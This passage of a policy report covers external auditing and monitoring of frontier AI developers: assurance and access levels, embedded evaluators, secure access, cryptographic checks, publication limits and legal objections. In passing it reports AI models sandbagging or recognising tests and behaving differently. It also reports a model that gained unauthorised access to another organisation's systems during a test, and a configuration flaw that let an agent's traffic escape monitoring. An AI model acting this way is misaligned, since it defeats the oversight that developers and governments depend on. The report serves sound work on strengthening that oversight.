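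Interviews show how people apply the written rules. OpenAI's records contain the security alert of 27 June, but a monitor would have to ask the staff on call why they thought the test could continue. Companies may restrict what a monitor can do with the answers. Under the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip, but also lets it keep an employee's account out of the report if no document supports it.

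A monitor who visits the premises can compare the machines with the records, check who can reach them and look for tampering. These four kinds of access cannot replace one another. For example, a full description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor, and a monitor with only a week cannot make much use of a thousand documents.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues group these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at the previous level.

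| Level | Length | Main access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters off; some documents and interviews | Finds glaring problems; relies heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; unredacted safety documents; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across the company | Finds negligence and selective reporting; assumes no active deception | $1 million or more |
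| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any relevant record, person or process; extensive continuous monitoring | Finds most concealment; trusts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

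The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, defined as those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the leaders, which could be, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The paper does not say who should meet the two highest levels, though it suggests governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

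In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Higher levels also require more independence. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, so Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, could not audit Anthropic at that level.

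The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are rough, and the upper ones look too low. At AVERI's budget of about $460,000 per employee, $5 million a year would pay for about 11 people. Apollo is using six people to study one subject at OpenAI, and an AAL-3 team would have to follow every model and major decision.

### The Access Levels for European evaluations

Charnock and colleagues designed their three Access Levels (ALs) for a narrower task, testing a model for dangerous abilities. Each level again adds to the one before. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term.

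| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filters off | Sensitive topics in the training data; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
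| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Settings used in the product; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Activations, the monitor's own training objectives and direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports; rules on staff access | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

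The paper interprets the three levels as corresponding to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. It acknowledges that others may read the code differently. It describes AL1 as the minimum the code requires and AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

The levels in the two schemes do not match, even though Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood helped write both. AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, which the European scheme classes as grey-box access and leaves out of AL1. AL3 gives a deep view of one model but shows little of the rest of the company, so it falls well short of AAL-3. A government contract should therefore list the access it requires item by item, because the two sides could interpret the same level number differently.

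### Testing a claim about internal models

Suppose a developer states that none of the models its staff use can complete more than 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Staff use 30 models, and one of them, an experimental version, can complete 35%. The managers who made the claim may not know this. The figures here are illustrative.

At AAL-1, a monitor tests the company's main model, which completes 10 of 100 tasks. Allowing for chance, its true rate is probably between 6% and 17%. The monitor can report that this model, prompted in this way, is below the threshold, but it has to rely on what the company says about the other 29 models.

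At AL2, the monitor gets a firmer answer about the same model. If a little fine-tuning on similar tasks raised its score to 25%, the model probably had much of the ability already, and the monitor could ask whether the company meant its claim to cover such cases. At AL3, the monitor might also learn whether the model was deliberately underperforming. Neither level would reveal the experimental version unless the company had submitted it for testing.

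At AAL-2, the monitor can ask for a list of the models in use, choose some at random and repeat the company's tests. Choosing five of the 30 gives it a one-in-six chance of testing the experimental version, and choosing 15 gives it a one-in-two chance. It can also confirm that the company ran the tests it reported for those models. Random selection fails if the experimental version is missing from the list, though an engineer might mention it in an interview.

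An AAL-3 monitor can check for hidden training runs by comparing the company's computing power with its records. Suppose the chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the records account for 92. No hidden training run can have used more than the remaining 8. If training a new frontier model takes 20 units, the monitor can rule out a secret one, but not a version fine-tuned from an existing model, which takes far less work. The monitor would also need to search the stored models and the logs of what staff run, and would then probably find the experimental version.

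All this assumes that the logs are genuine. At AAL-4, the chips would produce a cryptographic record of what they had run, separate teams would check it, and inspectors would arrive unannounced to look for machines missing from the records. The monitor could confirm or refute the claim even if the company were trying to deceive it, unless the company had found a way to evade detection that nobody had thought of. An AAL-4 audit would still not show whether 20% was a sensible threshold, and the finding would need updating when staff began using a 31st model.

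A case from August 2026 shows how much private documents can add. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The private report was part of the evidence behind METR's finding that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version was not false, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that the company was further from the threshold.

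Even with its access, METR was uncertain how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR used benchmark scores to estimate that the models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A monitor with full access to the data may therefore still be unable to tell a government whether a company has crossed a threshold.

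### What monitors received in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, some evaluators had at most a quarter of the time that the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most other evaluators had only the access that customers had. In a December 2025 review of the field, Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes left evaluators' names and methods out of their reports, and often updated systems without inviting evaluators back.

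Government institutes got better access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of their design and known weaknesses.

METR meanwhile gained access to documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR did not think its methods at the time would withstand a developer that tried to game them. METR (2026) again received an unredacted report when it reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its access was less complete for Anthropic's February report on automated research, which relied heavily on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says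 that METR had seen some of this evidence, but through other projects with the company.

The longer engagements began in the second half of 2026.

| Engagement | Working days (the code asks for at least 20) | What the monitor could see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo and the British institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Fewer than 5 | The model before release |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About 55 | The private risk report; data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use; about 15 interviews |
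| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | About 30 planned | Internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | About 85 planned | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, before OpenAI narrowed the pilot |

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, since it lasted months and combined private records with interviews. But it used the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff and dealt mainly with the speed of research, while an AAL-2 audit would cover safety practices more broadly. At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities within a single training run, testing checkpoints and reading records of the model's attempts at tasks.

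Monitors have gained more in time than in access to the models' inner workings. Goodfire has the clearest white-box role, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It also plans to publish some. A government would therefore learn less from Goodfire than from the other assessors, even though Goodfire examines the models most deeply.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry that deep access will leak their secrets. Token probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes recovering one layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry ideas between them without meaning to. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

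Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the model on their own servers, record what evaluators do and show each person only what the task requires. This is convincing for grey-box access, because Carlini and colleagues worked through an interface open to ordinary customers, and a vetted evaluator under contract adds little to that risk. It is less convincing for white-box access, which could help someone reconstruct larger parts of a model. Some of the tools meant to prevent this have run only on small test systems.

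Outside evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the work. Deeper access can also shorten the test, because token probabilities give a precise result from fewer attempts, so a company that wants a quick evaluation has a reason to show more of the model. The developer may change the model during the 20 days, so that the evaluator tests a version the public never receives. Evaluators could do most of their tests on an earlier checkpoint and use the last few days to check what has changed.

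The dispute over publication is harder to settle. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It gives this as a reason for showing the material to evaluators. But because Anthropic redacted METR's report, readers had to trust METR's judgment. A government could avoid this problem by requiring an unredacted copy for its own officials.

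If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as accounting standards allow when a client withholds evidence. This gives a monitor some leverage without any legal power, but only if customers, insurers or officials act on an unfavourable conclusion.

### How often to look

A test just before release is cheap and takes place while the company still has to decide whether to release the model. Three weeks or less is usually enough to find obvious weaknesses but not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and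 behave differently.

A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as management, security and staff attitudes, but it is a poor way to catch an incident in progress. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first sign of trouble on 26 May and the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. A one-day audit on a random day of the year would have had about a one in eight chance of falling in that period, and a quarterly visit about one in two. A monthly visit would certainly have fallen in it, but the visitors might have misread the alerts, as OpenAI's own staff did.

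Brundage and colleagues would base the timing of each review on how fast its subject changes. They suggest a deep review of management and security once or twice a year, an extra review after a major training run, release or incident, and constant automated checks on settings and model behaviour. With such checks, a government could find out the same day if a company switched off a filter. Automated checks are less useful for questions that need judgment, such as whether managers are ignoring warnings, so a monitor needs people on site to answer those.

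### Staff placed inside the company

The best-known call to put monitors inside AI companies came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed something closer to aircraft certification in June 2026. Outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The testers would be either a public agency or private bodies that the government authorised and inspected.

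In September Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It had three steps, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limit the pace of progress.
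3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with matters such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trained them. They would see far more than a tester under the June proposal, but nobody would gain the power to stop a release.

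Nolan reported that evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, but the terms announced in October were narrower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic could require them to remove some sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company could not veto their conclusions. METR also kept the right to say when its findings depended on material that Anthropic had removed. The terms therefore let METR publish its conclusions, but not always all the evidence for them.

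Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR has nonetheless publicly disputed Anthropic's risk reports, which suggests that the ties have not stopped it from criticizing the company. Anthropic's ability to withdraw authority is a more serious problem for a government, because the company could end the arrangement just when officials most needed information. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

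American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s, on much stronger terms. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded the programme to at least two inspectors at each plant. Federal rules give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, require the operator to provide an office, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors work for the government, so the operator cannot send them home or edit their reports.

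Their presence did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Over several years, leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, until only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. Workers found the hole in March 2002. The commission reviewed the case and concluded that it had failed to put together information it already had.

Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, failed in a similar way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on complex trades. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the results of these trades out of its standard reports. But the bank had reported repeated breaches of its risk limits, and the examiners did not follow them up. An embedded AI monitor could miss a warning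 in the same way, so someone has to be responsible for reading and following up each type of alert.

Inspectors who spend years in one company may also start to see things as its managers do. This is a form of capture, which is when a monitor or regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to check. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, examined the culture of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 and found its supervisors too deferential to banks. One person told his team that capture had set in within three weeks.

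The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits inspectors to seven years at one plant, and since 2004 a federal law has made senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they recently supervised. If capture can begin within weeks, these limits may come too late, but shorter postings would require many more people. METR's team of six at Anthropic equals about a quarter of its 25 listed technical staff. If METR replaced the whole team every year, nearly all 25 would have worked inside Anthropic after four years. A government that wanted frequent rotation would have to train several organisations for the work.

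## Protecting secrets while giving access

If a government rotates assessors through several organisations to prevent capture, more people will learn developers' secrets. Any of them could lose a laptop, join a rival or talk too freely. Developers cite this risk as a reason for refusing access, so a monitor that can show how it protects what it sees is in a better position to ask for more access.

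### What could leak

The weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, attribute the leak to human and technical errors and weak protection.

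A rival that learned enough about a developer's training methods could build a similar model without the weights. In 2025 US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the computing systems Google uses to train AI. Employees can often move straight to a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside evaluator who has agreed to a strict waiting period before doing so may in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee.

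Test results are also dangerous, because an attacker can copy the method from a report that explains how an evaluator got past a safeguard. Logs of how people and agents use a model contain private data, and the people it concerns never agreed to let a monitor read it.

Developers also worry about what a government will do with commercial information. The department that receives a safety report may belong to the same government that buys the company's models, taxes its profits and investigates it under competition law. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes misuse by the intended recipients among the hazards of reporting safety information.

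The monitor's own computers are another weak point, as METR's stolen key and exposed entry point showed. The model can also cause problems there. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the incidents the company had reported took place in third parties' test environments, so it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

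### Rooms, devices and people

The most cautious arrangement keeps the material in the developer's building and brings the monitor to it. Other fields have done this for years. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of that side's lawyers, and take no copies away.

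Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors on the premises can safely see more than remote ones, because the developer controls the laptops, the network and the doors. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic supports their argument. The METR researcher found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitoring system ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

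This kind of access takes time and makes the monitor somewhat less independent. Escorts and company laptops let the developer see which files the monitor opens, and employees may not speak freely in front of an escort. Visits can also be too short. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but needed six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so many records to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

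Restrictions on notes can hinder monitoring more than escorts do. If the developer's lawyers review the notes, they learn what the monitor suspects before it has finished, and managers have time to prepare an answer. A neutral third party could instead hold the notes and let the monitor consult them while writing its report, which would still stop the monitor from carrying secrets away. If copies are banned and a government wants a second team to repeat part of the work, the developer would have to preserve the original files, and the second team would need a way to check that nobody had altered them.

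Remote access through a controlled interface is cheaper and lets evaluators use their own tools. The developer can limit the number of queries, but it also sees the monitor's test questions and could use them to train its next model. Evaluators also need login credentials, which attackers try to steal. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of data. An evaluator with credentials for several developers' models would be a similarly attractive target. Physical security keys and logins that expire automatically reduce this risk at almost no cost to the monitor.

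Developers can also vet the assessors. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly needs a state's consent to each nuclear inspector it sends there, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could use this power to reject the assessor most likely to find a fault, so it should at least have to tell the government why.

A security clearance is a government's vetting for access to classified material. Tests that involve nuclear weapons require it, but it can take months and usually excludes foreigners, which shrinks an already small pool of specialists. Cleared staff may also have to submit their writing for official review. A cleared team would suit a defence ministry better than a legislature that wants a public report.

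Confidentiality agreements are the easiest protection to arrange. They can penalize an assessor for using knowledge of a company's training methods elsewhere, but they can't remove that knowledge. Financial auditors work under confidentiality rules and still publish an opinion on every client, so a monitor could also publish its conclusions while keeping the evidence secret.

### The RUSI framework

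Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their framework for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI held three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google supported the project. The report, published in May 2026, identifies seven risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model:

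- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by inserting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake reveals sensitive material.
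- **Credential compromise:** an attacker uses an evaluator's stolen login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the work has ended, and someone exploits it.

Any of these could lead to "weaponisation", the use of the model to do real harm. The framework centres on a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps the attacker but is not the main route, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table lists the high ratings, with an example of what could go wrong.

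| What the evaluator can reach | High risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Safety bypass | Patterns in the refusals show an attacker how to reword a request |
| Weights and inner workings, read only | Model theft; accidental exposure | A badly configured storage account exposes the weights |
| The power to change the model | Manipulation; safety bypass; weaponisation; access persistence | Somebody removes the safety training |
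| System prompts and settings | None | Knowing the prompt still helps an attacker to hijack the model |
| Training data and methods | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure | A competitor obtains the recipe |
| Test results | Accidental exposure | A leaked report reveals weaknesses |
| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence | A backdoor in a connected tool lets an attacker return |
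| Servers and chips | Credential compromise; access persistence | An intruder gets in and is hard to detect or remove |

Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model the most dangerous kind of access, and queries and test results the least dangerous overall. But they still rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for test results, which are what a monitor sends to a government. A ministry therefore has to protect its copy of a report as carefully as the evaluator does.

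For most of the risks, the framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns responsibility for them. To prevent model theft, for example, the developer keeps the weights in secure hardware from which they can't be exported. The two sides together log and review sessions and screen staff, and the contract requires data to be destroyed. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls and share responsibility for nearly all the others with the evaluator. An evaluator should pass a security assessment before getting access. If it discovers a dangerous capability, it should tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. In return, the contract should protect good-faith research from liability.

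The taskforce also wants developers, evaluators and policymakers to agree on common terms for levels of access, write shared security standards, and revise the ratings as evidence comes in from real evaluations. They are not yet close to agreeing on terms. The framework borrows the three Access Levels designed for European evaluations, but its third level includes access to the model's weights, while the original third level only allowed evaluators to view the model's activity.

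The ratings rest largely on expert judgment, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of their examples, such as the Drift theft, did not involve evaluators, so they don't show how often evaluators leak. The list of controls omits model manipulation, even though that is a main reason for rating the power to change a model so highly. The framework also leaves out access by regulators and the police, and its duty to report dangerous capabilities is owed only to the developer. A government could adopt the framework's rules on logins, storage and staff screening almost unchanged, but would have to write its own rules on what the monitor must tell officials.

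### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

The measures described so far limit what a monitor can do with a secret it has seen. Cryptography can sometimes let a monitor check a claim without seeing the secret.

The simplest tool is a commitment, made with a standard program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash, as long as the developer adds random characters to prevent guessing. If a developer sent a monitor the hash of its security log every night, the monitor would learn nothing about the log's contents. If the monitor later asked for the entries from 27 June, it could recalculate the hash and see whether anyone had changed them since.

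The developer can also hash each record separately and keep combining the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It sends the monitor that last hash. To prove later that a particular record was among a million, the developer needs to show only the record and about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

This makes sampling possible. Suppose that 1,000 of the million records are false, and that the monitor picks 3,000 at random after it has received the hash. The chance that it picks at least one false record is:

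1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The monitor would have read only 0.3% of the records. It would still need other evidence, such as an interview or an electricity bill, to recognise a false record.

Cryptographic commitments work today on ordinary computers. They prove that nobody has altered a record since a certain date, but not that the record was true or complete to begin with. For example, if staff never logged an incident, the hash would still match.

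Testing a model in secret is harder, because both sides have something to hide. The developer wants to keep its weights, and after the dispute over FrontierMath a monitor has good reason to keep its questions. A neutral data centre could run the test as follows:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The developer sends the model and the monitor sends the questions, both encrypted.
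3. The chips decrypt them inside a sealed area that neither side can read, run the test and release only the score.
4. The monitor keeps a hash of the tested weights, so that it can later check whether the developer is using the same model.

The sealed area is called a trusted execution environment, and some Nvidia chips already offer one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected basic versions of such tests to be possible soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A government checking a domestic company usually faces a weaker opponent, so it could reasonably try the method on less sensitive tests first. But a monitor that receives only a score cannot see whether the model cheated or recognised the test. The monitor would learn more if the approved program also released a few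 transcripts.

Methods for checking how a developer used its chips are mostly still being researched. One idea is to repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed a jointly verified data centre of this kind, along with special-purpose checking devices in ordinary data centres. They judged that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. They were more hopeful about a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and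 add it to existing chips.

They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry enough data to answer users' questions but not enough for the group to join a large training run. An inspector would not have to read any of the developer's code.

Physical inspection can often replace cryptography that is not yet good enough. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if companies or states let them in. A government that cannot wait for better cryptography therefore has to ask developers for more intrusive access.

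### What the monitor may publish

The monitor's contract may prevent it from telling anyone what it found. A developer can agree to a detailed report, a summary, a bare statement that a review took place, or nothing. The bare statement may be worse than nothing, since readers can easily assume the result was good. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with the monitor in control of the text.

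A developer's power to redact a report matters as much as the report's promised length. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report let METR publish without their approval, but the report does not mark each place where METR left out supporting context. Amodei has proposed letting developers remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not findings they object to only because they are unfavourable. Developers could still use the commercial exception to remove many unfavourable findings, because almost any serious safety failure would hurt sales.

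One remedy is for the monitor to read the full version and comment on the redactions. When Anthropic redacted its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it said it would ask every reviewer who saw the full text whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) counted five redactions, of which Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. METR also tries to mark where in its reviews its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. Both practices take little effort, and a government could require them in every contract.

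Developers have a fair claim to see a draft of the monitor's report, because they can correct errors and spot secrets that the monitor has missed. The contract should give them a fixed number of days to respond, because otherwise they could delay the report until the model it describes is out of date. Some contracts may also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a government should accept it only if officials still receive the unredacted findings.

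### Warning officials and avoiding lawsuits

Even a prompt public report is too slow for an emergency. METR's public account of its work inside Anthropic describes no procedure to follow if the company declines to act on a serious finding. Anthropic did fix one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a monitor should first tell a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases the government. This order suits a slow problem, such as managers who keep postponing a repair. It would waste time during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's leaders did not understand what was happening. For dangers to people outside the company, a contract could require the monitor to alert the developer and a named government office at the same time. The contract should also define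 these dangers in advance and list what the monitor may disclose, to avoid arguments about secrecy during an incident.

Since 2016, US trade-secret law has protected people who disclose a secret to an official in confidence, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. If a monitor found an alarming ability in an unreleased model but no breach of the law, it would need protection in its contract or in a new statute to report the ability to officials.

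Evaluators also risk lawsuits over the tests themselves, because trying to break into a system can look like a crime. A developer can reduce this risk by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The US government's cybersecurity agency already advises organisations to make such promises to people who look for flaws in their systems. But the promise binds only the developer. If a model under test escaped and damaged another company's servers, that company could still sue and prosecutors could still bring charges. Only legislation could protect the evaluator against them, and it should not cover carelessness, because liability gives evaluators a reason to contain the dangerous models they test.

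The monitor's files may end up in court too. A federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to give the people suing it a consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require the monitor to warn the developer of such an order, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential, but the court may refuse.

### Objections to compelled access

A developer that volunteers for monitoring can negotiate all these terms. If a law forced it to admit a monitor, it could challenge the law in court, and in the United States it could make several constitutional arguments.

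The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a workplace against the owner's wishes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show the police their guest registers on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral official review the demand first. The Court has exempted a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, but not AI development.

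These decisions restrict inspection procedures more than the inspections themselves. The 1978 ruling allows a warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if a neutral plan selected the business, and a random schedule of AI audits could meet that test. For documents, a law could give the developer a few days to challenge a request before a judge. Constitutional limits would still apply if the government hired a private monitor. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had required or encouraged them. It upheld the tests because of the danger to the public, which is also the main argument for inspecting AI developers.

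Companies can also argue that forced disclosure takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property. The government could owe compensation if it had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed or used them, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Legislators can therefore reduce this risk by stating clearly in advance who will see the information and for what purpose.

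Free speech is a less obvious problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule that forced developers to publish their opinions about the dangers of their models might be challenged on the same grounds. Letting a monitor read the records and write its own opinion would avoid some of this problem, because the developer would not have to express a view it did not hold.

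If a monitor could read users' conversations and pass them to officials, the police might see material for which they would otherwise need a warrant. A law could require developers to remove users' identities from logs before sharing them, and forbid the monitor from handing over users' data without a court order. Officials might also use compelled access to pressure a company whose model gives political answers they dislike. Limiting the monitor to investigating a short list of dangers would make this harder, but it would also stop the monitor from investigating dangers nobody had thought to list.

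Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to only some parts of government, to limit the use of commercial information for other purposes. American law already has a strict rule of this kind for statistics, which bars the Census Bureau from giving a firm's answers to the tax authorities or using them to regulate the firm. A similar rule for AI monitoring would reassure developers, but it would need an exception for imminent danger.

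Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less thoroughly, since they cannot be sued over a result they never obtained. They propose protecting developers from liability that arises from their reports. Broad protection could excuse a company that reported a danger and then ignored it. Aviation law has a narrower protection: people suing over a plane crash may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but they can still prove negligence from other records and witnesses.

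## How far a monitor's findings can be relied on

Rules on secrecy and liability make it easier for a developer to share what it knows, but a monitor can still miss something important that the developer hasn't discovered, even if nobody tries to mislead it. In March 2026 METR reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Two months earlier, an early version of that model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test. METR could not have learned of this from the risk report, because Anthropic found the incident only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

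### What the developer shows

Selective disclosure means sharing true information that leaves a false impression because of what is missing. Suppose a company runs a hacking test on its model ten times, with different software around the model, and the scores range from 12% to 31%. If the company hands over only the two lowest results, the monitor will draw a wrong conclusion from accurate data. Wording can have the same effect. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

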